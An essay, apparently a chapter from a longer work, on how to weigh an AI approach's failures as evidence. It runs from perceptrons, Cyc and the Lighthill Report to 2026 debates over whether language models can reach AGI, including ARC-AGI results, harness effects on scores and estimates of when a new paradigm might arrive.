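| Both on | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Lehigh University's exhibition page on the book *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* lists exclusive-or as one of the main problems the book identified. The book's introduction uses a harder task with the same structure, which is to tell whether a figure is all in one piece. For the case where each feature depends on only a small patch of the picture, Minsky and Papert drew a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces.

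Suppose the machine's total for the original figure is 1 below the threshold, and changing either end adds 2. With one end changed, the total is 1 above the threshold, and the machine correctly classifies the figure as being in one piece. But no feature covers both ends, so changing both must add 4. The total is then 3 above the threshold, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece. Larger patches can help, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points, the machine would need features that each cover many hundreds of points.

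These theorems are still true, but they don't cover networks in which training can adjust a hidden layer. Researchers already knew that such networks were more powerful, and by 1961 engineers had published that extra layers let a network compute any logical function. But they didn't know how to train one. When the output is wrong, it is clear what the output unit should have produced, but not what the hidden units should have. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford and researchers at the nearby Stanford Research Institute tried repeatedly to solve this problem, but both groups had mostly moved on to other work by about 1966.

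*Chapter 9* of a university course on neural networks attributes the near-complete abandonment of the field for over a decade to the way people interpreted Minsky and Papert's book. That can't be the whole explanation, since two of the leading groups had given up before the book came out. But many readers did give one of its conjectures the same authority as its theorems. Minsky and Papert said they expected the extension to many layers to be sterile, but described this as an intuitive judgement that someone should investigate. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, accepted that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer machines were the heart of the approach. He also pointed out that more than half of it was about things perceptrons can do.

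In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a way of training hidden layers. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change in any weight slightly changes the error. Calculus can then be used to work out how to adjust every weight in every layer. Papert describes a small network that learned exclusive-or this way in 2,232 training steps, or 558 for each of the four combinations of inputs. He thought it was more useful to ask which tasks such a network would learn quickly and which even more slowly than to ask whether we should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

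A proof can also cover the right approach but a harder goal than the one people care about. *Technology Forecasting* describes critics who note that protein folding belongs to a class of very hard computational problems and conclude that nobody will solve it well. Such results usually concern exact answers in the worst cases, but AlphaFold is useful because it gives good approximate answers for proteins that exist.

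A critic who cites a proof should list its assumptions, and a defender should say which assumption the next version drops and what is lost as a result. For example, adding a trainable hidden layer to the perceptron allowed it to compute exclusive-or, but removed the guarantee that training would find the right weights.

### Were the needed resources available?

Backpropagation supplied the missing component. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a neural network to read handwritten digits from American envelopes. The network had about 10,000 adjustable weights, learned from 7,291 images, and took three days to train. It misread about 5% of new digits. The network was a practical success, but for the next two decades most computer vision researchers still preferred other methods for recognising objects in photographs.

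The change came with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In an annual contest that began in 2010, programs learned from about 1.2 million of these images and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. The organisers counted an answer as wrong only if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network that got 15.3% wrong, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

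Their network had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's, and it learned from over 160 times as many images. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that can do many simple calculations at once. Nobody could have run this experiment in 1989, so the failure of networks in the 1990s to recognise a thousand kinds of object was very weak evidence that they never would.

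Methods had improved along with resources. The 2012 team used a simpler response curve that made training faster, and randomly switched off units during training so that the network would not rely too much on any one of them. In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of more resources by rebuilding LeCun's network. His laptop trained it in about 90 seconds. He then applied modern methods to the same small set of digits and cut the errors by about 60%. Researchers in 1989 therefore lacked some useful ideas as well as data and computing power, even for a task their machines could handle.

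Anyone can blame an approach's failures on missing resources. This defense is more convincing if the defender can say what is missing and if small versions already improve when they get more of it. Krizhevsky's team met both conditions. They reported that their network's performance depended on its size, and they expected faster processors and larger datasets to improve it further. By 2015, the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition was 3.6%, less than a quarter of theirs.

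Supporters of the one-layer perceptron could not have said the same in 1969. According to Minsky and Papert, perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines. The machines usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and making them larger or running them longer didn't usually help much.

### Does performance still rise with effort?

Suppose two programs both make errors 40% of the time, and the goal is 10%. Each time researchers double the total work on program A, its error rate falls by a fifth, to 32%, then 25.6%, then 20.5%. With the same doublings, program B's falls to 32%, then 30%, then 29.5%. If A's trend continues, it will reach the goal after about three more doublings, when the total work will be roughly nine times what has been done so far. B seems to be levelling off just above 29%, so more work of the same kind won't be enough.

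Cyc, the largest attempt to give a computer common sense by hand, shows how hard it can be to draw such a curve. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He had noticed that expert programs were brittle because they contained no knowledge outside their speciality. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a description of a rusty car, might diagnose measles. Lenat's team set out to write down the missing everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic, from which Cyc could draw conclusions.

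Lenat planned Cyc as a ten-year project. People were to enter knowledge by hand until the system had enough to understand ordinary text and learn most of the rest by reading. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc held about 30 million statements, 300 times the 100,000 facts that Minsky had once expected to be enough. Common estimates put the total effort at about 2,000 person-years and the cost at about $200 million. Reading had still not replaced most of the hand-coding.

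This failed prediction is the best evidence against Cyc's original plan. The number of statements measures the work that went in, so it is not evidence of success. A learning curve would also require regular results on the same tests, and Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, published few. In a rare comparison in the early 2000s, called Project Halo, Cycorp and two other teams encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook so that their programs could answer exam questions. The best results roughly equaled a 3 out of 5 on the American exam for advanced high-school students, but the encoding cost about $10,000 a page.

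Cyc's defenders have a reasonable case for some of what it does. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each premise, which language models can't reliably do. They wanted to combine Cyc with language models. Cyc also had paying customers, including a hospital that used it to find patients for medical studies.

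Defenders can also argue that Cyc was short of resources. Its $200 million over almost forty years was about $5 million a year, a tiny fraction of what technology companies now spend on AI infrastructure. But much of the companies' spending goes to a method that performs better with more computers. More money for hand-coding mostly pays for more people to write rules, and they have to keep their rules consistent with everyone else's.

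Some supporters of hand-written AI reply that they always expected it to be slow, so the lack of results proves nothing. In the terms used earlier, they are claiming that *d* is low, which as usual means they cannot also expect success soon.

Even a clear plateau is evidence mainly against the version people tested. The one-layer perceptrons of the 1960s had stopped improving, but a changed version later overtook its rivals. Similarly, Cyc's record is much stronger evidence about writing common sense by hand than about whether explicit logic might be useful as part of a larger system.

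### Does the obstacle outgrow every plausible remedy?

Performance may still be improving while the work needed for each further gain grows too quickly. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) argues that one general cause of AI's disappointments was researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger.

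A chess player often has about 35 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences. Looking eight moves ahead means considering 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further in the same time.

Lighthill saw the same obstacle almost everywhere. Machines could learn to recognise spoken digits, but learning seemed possible only with tiny vocabularies, and he called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". The recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". He admired a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could converse about blocks on a table, but noted that even a slow conversation about such a narrow subject took a large computer and very sophisticated programming. He thought the combinatorial explosion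 would prevent Winograd's methods from working in a much wider world.

Lighthill knew that programs could avoid much of the search by using *heuristics*, rules of thumb about where to look. In the same volume, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham gives the example of going first to London to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. The rule isn't always right, but it saves you from checking every road in England. Lighthill objected that people had to supply the heuristics for each subject, which made them a poor basis for general intelligence.

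The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied to Lighthill that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were looking for good heuristics to deal with it. He agreed that nobody yet knew how to make a program develop its own. But he called Lighthill's belief that heuristics would fail with large amounts of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could know how much heuristics could achieve. McCarthy also said that the field had recognised the problem from the beginning, though he admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. Needham mostly sided with Lighthill and doubted that researchers would find many general principles for using heuristics.

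Sutherland was right that the question was open, but "we cannot know yet" is a weak answer to the problem of exponential growth. A stronger answer is to name a method that slows the growth, and researchers already had one for chess. Alpha-beta pruning, which the AI researcher Donald Michie listed in his reply to Lighthill, skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case it cuts the 2.3 trillion sequences to about 3 million, so a program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

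IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, just inside the 25 years that Lighthill's forecast covered. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, and people had supplied much of its chess knowledge, as Lighthill would have expected. But in 2017 AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, learned to judge positions by playing against itself, given only the rules. It beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It had learned its own heuristics, which Sutherland had called an unsolved problem.

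Learning from examples also overcame the obstacle in other fields. By the late 1990s, networks descended from LeCun's were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques, and shops sold dictation programs with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. Useful machine translation came later, from systems that learned from large collections of text.

Lighthill did better than these examples suggest. He reported a general view that no highly general system able to learn and use a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. He refused to speculate beyond 2000. He was right that searching without knowledge is difficult, but too pessimistic about where the knowledge could come from. In Britain, where his survey had led to funding cuts, the next attempt at a major AI programme did not begin until a meeting in 1982.

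A search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem is strong evidence against an approach whose only remedy is faster hardware. The evidence is much weaker if the approach can avoid most of the search or if an approximate answer is good enough.

### Does the critic name a mechanism?

Dreyfus went beyond listing failures. He argued that people need judgement to know when a rule applies, and that adding another rule to decide this doesn't remove the need, because applying that rule takes judgement too. If he was right, programs built from explicit rules should fail at a recognisable set of tasks, including tasks nobody had tried yet.

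In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four groups. He thought programs could handle the first two, simple associations and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses. The third group, which included chess and Go, was formal in principle but too large to search completely, so programs would have to prune the search. The fourth contained activities that depend on the situation, such as translating ordinary language and recognising varied or distorted patterns, and he listed "none" for the kinds of program that could do them.

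Dreyfus's prediction was wrong about programs in general, since computers now translate and read distorted handwriting, but it was much more accurate about programs built from hand-written rules. Rule-based translation never became good enough for general use, and Cyc needed more and more rules without becoming able to learn by itself. In the same table, Dreyfus wrote that people learn the activities in his fourth group from examples, which is also how the programs that eventually succeeded at them learned.

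Programs also got better at the kind of problem posed by the story of Jack's kite. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with similar puzzles, named after Winograd, in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 a language model was getting about 90% of a standard set right, without anyone having written down rules about things like birthday presents. Researchers found, however, that statistical clues in the wording made some of the puzzles easier than intended.

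Dreyfus did worse on chess. He thought that good players zero in on promising parts of the board without first counting out the possibilities, and that programs that could only count would fall short. Human players may well think this way, but Deep Blue won by counting out possibilities. McCarthy's doubts about tree search were wrong for the same reason.

Naming a mechanism lets others test it on new cases. Suppose Dreyfus's theory gives a rule-based program a 90% chance of failing at each new everyday task, while the rival view, that the programs just need a little more knowledge, gives it a 50% chance. Three independent failures then multiply the odds in favour of Dreyfus's theory by (0.9 ÷ 0.5)³, or about 5.8. A critic who says only that AI has not succeeded yet gives no reason to expect failure at one task rather than another, so new cases can't support the criticism in the same way.

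In the book's 1992 edition, he also gave a reason to expect neural networks to fall short. He argued that a network would have to share human needs, emotions and something like a human body to generalise from its own experience as people do. Language models have none of these and still generalise to many new tasks, though critics dispute how similar this is to human generalisation. His argument against hand-written rules held up, which is some reason to take his argument about networks seriously, but the second argument needs its own evidence.

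### How much each kind of shortfall counts

An approach may also fall short because nobody has properly tried it or because the test is faulty. ImageNet shows how much a faulty test can matter. Many of its photographs contain several objects but have only one label, so a program that correctly names a dog can be marked wrong because the label is "ball". The contest therefore allowed five guesses. On the 2010 images, Krizhevsky's network had an error rate of 37.5% with one guess and 17.0% with five. Some of that difference comes from real mistakes, but someone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the network much worse than it was.

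| Kind of shortfall | Example | How strongly it counts against the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Proven limit | One-layer perceptrons and exclusive-or | Decisively for every version the proof covers, and very little for the rest |
| Plateau under rising effort | Larger perceptrons in the 1960s | Strongly for the version tested, less for a version that changes the part causing the plateau |
| Missing component | No way to train hidden layers | Moderately, and more if many capable people have searched for it |
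| Missing resources | Vision networks before large datasets and graphics processors | Weakly if small versions improve with more resources, more strongly if they don't |
| Never properly tried | Szilard's chain reaction before 1939 | Hardly at all, unless people avoided it because early results were bad |
| Faulty measurement | Photographs with several objects and one label | Not at all until someone corrects the test |

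An approach can move from one row to another. Networks with hidden layers lacked a component in 1965, and in 1990 they had it but lacked the data and computing power. A critic could have pointed to the same missing capability in both years, although the reason for it had changed.

People can also misclassify a shortfall. If a defender blames a lack of resources when the approach has plateaued, extra money will bring little progress. A critic who mistakes a missing component for a proven limit may persuade people to stop looking for that component.

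### Vindicated or replaced?

An approach that revives after a long failure may differ in important ways from the version that failed, even though its supporters usually say they were right all along. The network that won in 2012 kept Rosenblatt's central idea, that many simple units can learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of their connections, but it had several trainable layers, smoother units and a different training method. Someone who had spent fifty years improving one-layer perceptrons would not have arrived at it.

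Rosenblatt deserves more credit than that suggests. In a book published in 1962, he studied machines with more than one layer and described a procedure for sending corrections backwards through them, though a different one later succeeded. He had made this extension part of his research programme before critics forced anyone to defend it. So it seems fair to say that later work vindicated his programme, even though it replaced his machine.

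His critics were also partly right. Minsky and Papert wrote that a machine can't learn much at a useful rate without significant structure already in place. The 2012 network had such structure, because its designers built it to detect the same small patterns in every part of an image. Later networks worked with less built-in structure when they had far more data, so the need for structure also depended partly on resources.

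Sometimes a successful system combines two approaches that were once rivals, and the success can't be credited to either one alone. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to look ahead. Tree search came from the tradition that had displaced neural networks in the 1960s.

*Technology Forecasting* warns critics not to assume that a technology will still have the same components in twenty years. Defenders can make the opposite mistake and let the name of an approach cover anything that works. If "neural network" meant any machine that learns, no result could have counted against neural networks, and we could learn nothing about Rosenblatt's ideas from their success. It helps to ask which assumption the critics attacked and whether the new version still depends on it. Minsky and Papert's theorems were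 about single-layer machines, and the later networks had more than one layer. The people who objected to learning from examples in general turned out to be wrong, because the later networks still learned that way and succeeded.

The answer also affects how we should judge past funding decisions. The 2012 result is a much better argument for having paid people in 1970 to work out how to train hidden layers than for having funded larger one-layer perceptrons. Work on the limited machines was still useful. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised a rule for training a single layer by making small changes that reduce the average squared error. Engineers used it to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines and to make modems faster, and backpropagation extends the same idea to several layers.

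People can apply this distinction to an approach before it revives. Suppose a language model one day writes millions of logical rules and uses them to check its answers. That would support Lenat's belief that machines need explicit knowledge they can reason with, but it wouldn't show that he was right to have people write it by hand.

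## Do the gaps in today's language models count against them?

When Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, disagreed. In a post of 22 November 2026, reprinted by NDTV (2026), he wrote that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and implied that robots fall short of cats too.

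A level-5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions. Waymo's taxis are level 4, because they drive themselves only in places and conditions the company has approved.

LeCun had made the broader case in July at a conference in Paris. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him saying that large language models (LLMs) are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but won't lead to real intelligence. He thinks a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. The text used to train the largest LLMs contains about as much data and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

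Critics also point to shortfalls in continual learning and reliability, which are closer to ordinary office work. A developer trains a language model, freezes its weights and releases it, so the model can take notes on a job but doesn't get better at it the way a new employee does. On reliability, Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said in 2023 that he didn't expect language models to disappoint economically, but that if they did, it would be because people still had to double-check their answers.

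R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saying that for a quarter of a century he has heard researchers promise to solve these problems "next year with a little bit more data". Broken promises are fair evidence against a research approach, but language models of the current kind are less than ten years old, so the promises broken during most of that period count against other systems.

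Many researchers share some of these doubts. For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling, so a researcher who expected one new idea to bring AGI by 2030 could have given the same answer.

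The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general intelligence would have ability X.
2. Today's language models lack X.
3. They lack it because of the method behind them.
4. So that method cannot produce a general intelligence.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what X is. Plenty of intelligent people can't drive, and chess programs reached grandmaster level without the pattern recognition that McCarthy thought they needed. The second premise can go out of date within months. The argument depends most on the third, because it must hold for every future version of the method as well as the one people have tested.

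### Does the method cause the gap?

Driving is an awkward example for LeCun. Driverless cars mostly run on networks that engineers trained for driving, so their limits are little evidence about language models in particular. His comparison with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours challenges how slowly deep learning learns, and his own alternative uses deep learning too. One reply NDTV collected was that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". LeCun could accept that, since he thinks machines lack exactly those years of watching the world.

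He has also given reasons that apply directly to language models. The best known is about errors. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has almost none. LeCun concluded in 2023 that nobody could fix this without redesigning the models.

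The formula is correct, but it rests on a strong assumption, that a slip is never repaired. If the model notices and repairs 99 of every 100 slips, *e* falls to 0.01% and the 1,000-token answer has a 90% chance of being right. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and these models often catch a mistake and go back. The Riemann proof ran to about 17 million lines of code, which would have been hopeless if errors had piled up, but Lean rejected every faulty step. LeCun's mechanism may therefore still hold where errors can't be caught easily, such as in driving in traffic.

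A second reason is that text leaves out too much about the physical world. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it, but no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By 2023, about a year later, language models could correctly say what happens to the object. They had either found the fact in text or worked it out from other facts. That doesn't give them a child's intuitive understanding of objects, but LeCun was wrong that they would never learn this fact from text.

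Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes a more careful argument about continual learning. Language models get most of their ability by imitating text that people wrote. Months of studying a new subject change a person's brain, and a model with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only the text in its context window. Byrnes doesn't think imitation can teach a model to do that.

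Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued about whether he is right. One pointed out that developers already change a model's weights long after it has finished training to imitate text, and stop only because they want to release it. On this view the obstacle is mostly economic, because a company that let its copy of a model learn on the job would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. Another reader replied that an imitation learner can't be converted afterwards, and that continual learning would need a different design from the start. Nobody has a proof either way, so for now continual learning is a missing component rather than a proven limit. Its absence counts moderately against language models, and will count for more if well-funded laboratories try hard to add it and fail.

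### What language models were not supposed to manage

Predictions about a specific test are easier to check than claims about intelligence. Some of the best-known tests come from ARC Prize, a non-profit which designs puzzles that are easy for most people but hard for machines. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says the tests measure the gap that remains.

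Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a test that ARC Prize released in March 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. At the time, language models that answered without step-by-step reasoning scored 0%, and the best reasoning systems scored a few per cent. ARC Prize said that scaling up existing systems would not be enough, and that researchers needed new ways for a system to adapt to each task. In February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini that reasons for a long time scored 84.6%.

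In its review of 2025, ARC Prize credits the year's progress mainly to *refinement loops*, in which a system repeatedly proposes a solution, gets feedback and improves it. ARC Prize was right that scaling alone wasn't enough, but researchers added the missing part to language models within a year and didn't have to replace them.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal, learn the rules and plan. People can solve all of them. The best language model at the time scored 0.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July.

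In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses developer-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000.

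Many news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits making the same comparison and gives the proper one, 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The harness also matters to the third premise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that Sol had scored badly partly because the official set-up discarded its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels once its reasoning was retained and its history compressed. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support it. Anyone who had blamed the method for Sol's failure at that game would have been wrong, because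 Sol went on to solve it without any change to the method.

ARC Prize also noticed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. ARC Prize calls these symbolic world models. Astra built small ones as it played, though only of simple games on a grid, whereas LeCun says that language models lack a world model.

Something similar happened in mathematics. In November 2024 Terence Tao looked at some of the harder problems in FrontierMath, a new collection from Epoch AI, and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese report on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, gives the model's Tier 4 score as 97.6%.

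| Test | Best early score | Later score | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | A few per cent, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | The later system used far more reasoning on each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | This is the score to compare with other developers' models |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | No comparable score | 99.9%, September 2026 | OpenAI designed the memory features |
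| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | Epoch had removed or corrected faulty problems, leaving 43 of the original 50 |

LeCun's claim about robots has held up much better. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive, but it is still one mistake in every 25 parts, at one kind of factory task. No robot on sale can be relied on to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen, find the cutlery and lay the table, as an eight-year-old can. By the end of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of model performance, but that index doesn't test physical tasks.

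### Passing tests without general ability

Critics can accept every score in the table and still deny that language models are becoming general. Developers know which tests get attention, and they train systems on similar problems, so a system may learn to do well on those tests without learning much else.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that the company trained only on ARC-style puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series, after a little over four hours on a single chip. The network can't hold a conversation or do anything else, so a score of 76% on that test doesn't prove general ability.

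The same network solved only about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2, which weakens the result as evidence against language models. The same Claude or Astra model that takes these tests also writes software and proves theorems, so its scores don't come from being good at one kind of puzzle.

One way to check whether models' ability is general is to give them a new test before anyone has had time to prepare for it. If it is general, a model that has mastered the old test should do fairly well on the new one. In early 2026 the best systems scored over 80% on ARC-AGI-2, but in March the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. At first sight, this strongly supports the critics.

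But ARC Prize chose games that people could solve and current models couldn't. Scores on any test built that way will start near zero, however general the models are, just as an exam made up of questions a student got wrong will make the student look ignorant. In a fairer experiment, someone who doesn't know what models find hard would write a large, varied set of tasks and keep them secret. They would then give the tasks to a model whose weights were frozen before the tasks existed, using the same harness for every task. The critics' reply would look much weaker if first-time scores rose steadily from one model to the next, and much stronger if they rose only on kinds of task that developers had already seen.

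Even that wouldn't cover everything. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning from ARC Prize's organisers that its games are closed and deterministic. Unlike in an office or hospital job, the same move always has the same effect and nothing outside the game matters.

### Has AGI already arrived?

This dispute assumes that nobody has built AGI, but some people reject that assumption. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters at Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it at best "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa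 Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

OpenAI defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also has a test called GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. Even a good result wouldn't settle whether Astra meets the definition, because GDPval sets separate tasks and a job is more than a series of them. OpenAI had just nearly completed ARC Prize's test, but ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

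Other people define AGI much more loosely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had already been achieved, but R&D World notes that he meant an agent able to create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes a more serious case by separating how general a system is from how good it is, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were poor at most things but could attempt almost any task. He and Peter Norvig therefore argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who used the term long before companies did, disagree. Goertzel finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and Bach thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't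 need to read the whole internet.

If Agüera y Arcas's definition is right, the critics' argument fails, because work on language models has already produced a general intelligence. On the Forecasting Research Institute's much stricter definition, AGI is clearly still missing. This disagreement is mostly about what "AGI" means, since most of the people involved would agree about what Astra can do. They would learn more from arguing about a specific ability, such as continual learning.

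### How long is the wait for a new paradigm?

Scott Alexander, an American blogger, argued in May 2026 that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if the critics are right that it needs a new paradigm, a change as large as the invention of language models. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he first asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. LeCun's alternative keeps deep learning, and Marcus wants to combine it with something else. So the critics are mostly asking for a change about as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. At most they want something as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

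He then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that Davidson criticised with his example of a month-old building. If *t* years have passed since the last such advance, the chance that the next one comes within *y* years is

*y* ÷ (*t* + *y*).

For an advance like the transformer, *t* was 9 in 2026, which gives a 3 ÷ 12 = 25% chance of one within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance like deep learning, *t* was 16, which gives about a 25% chance within five years. People who expect language models to reach AGI by themselves often give similar dates for it.

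Lindy's law is Davidson's formula for counting failures with *k* = 1, which treats a new paradigm as certain to arrive in the first year after the old one. With *k* = 10, the chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years falls from 25% to 3 ÷ 21, or 14%. Alexander's figures are therefore probably too high, but anyone who wants to be confident that AGI is far off needs a figure much lower than 14%.

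The next big advance might not be the one AGI needs. A discovery as important as the transformer could make robots more agile without helping with continual learning. If only half of such advances would supply the missing ability, the 14% falls to 7%, and it falls further if AGI needs two such advances.

Alexander also expects little delay between the discovery and its full use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks companies spent most of that time building larger computers, which they now have. One of his readers doubted that a new kind of learner would be useful so quickly. If an early version needed 100 times as much practice as a person, an employer would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and nobody would bother. The company that made it would still have a reason to keep improving it, though, because it could wait longer for results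 than an employer could.

His last argument is that language models still improve with scale, so laboratories have little reason to look elsewhere. If the improvement stopped, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried the alternatives they already had. However, neural network researchers once needed more than twenty years to find and adopt a good way of training hidden layers. A wait that long seems unlikely now, because there are vastly more researchers and they have AI to help them, but a few months seems optimistic.

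This argument is about whether anyone will reach AGI soon. It is not a defense of language models, and LeCun could agree with nearly all of it. In January 2025 he said the current paradigm probably had three to five years left before a better one replaced it.

### The same standard for the rivals

LeCun is now trying to build that replacement. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding. The company aims to build a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how its surroundings will change.

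The design LeCun favours, called JEPA, avoids predicting every detail. In a video of a tree in the wind, a system that had to predict each pixel would waste most of its capacity on the leaves. JEPA has one network that turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers and another that predicts the numbers for the next stretch, so the numbers can describe the tree without tracking each leaf. Training has to prevent a trivial solution in which the first network gives the same numbers for every video, which makes the second network's predictions always correct.

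In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released a model trained on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, and the arms picked up and moved new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is promising, but far short of what an eight-year-old can do. According to Tech Times, researchers in LeCun's circle gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in papers from late May 2026, and also found that current models are still brittle.

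The argument of the November post also applies to AMI. A general intelligence could drive anywhere after 20 hours of practice, and no world model can. If being unable to do this shows that language models are the wrong method, it should show the same about world models.

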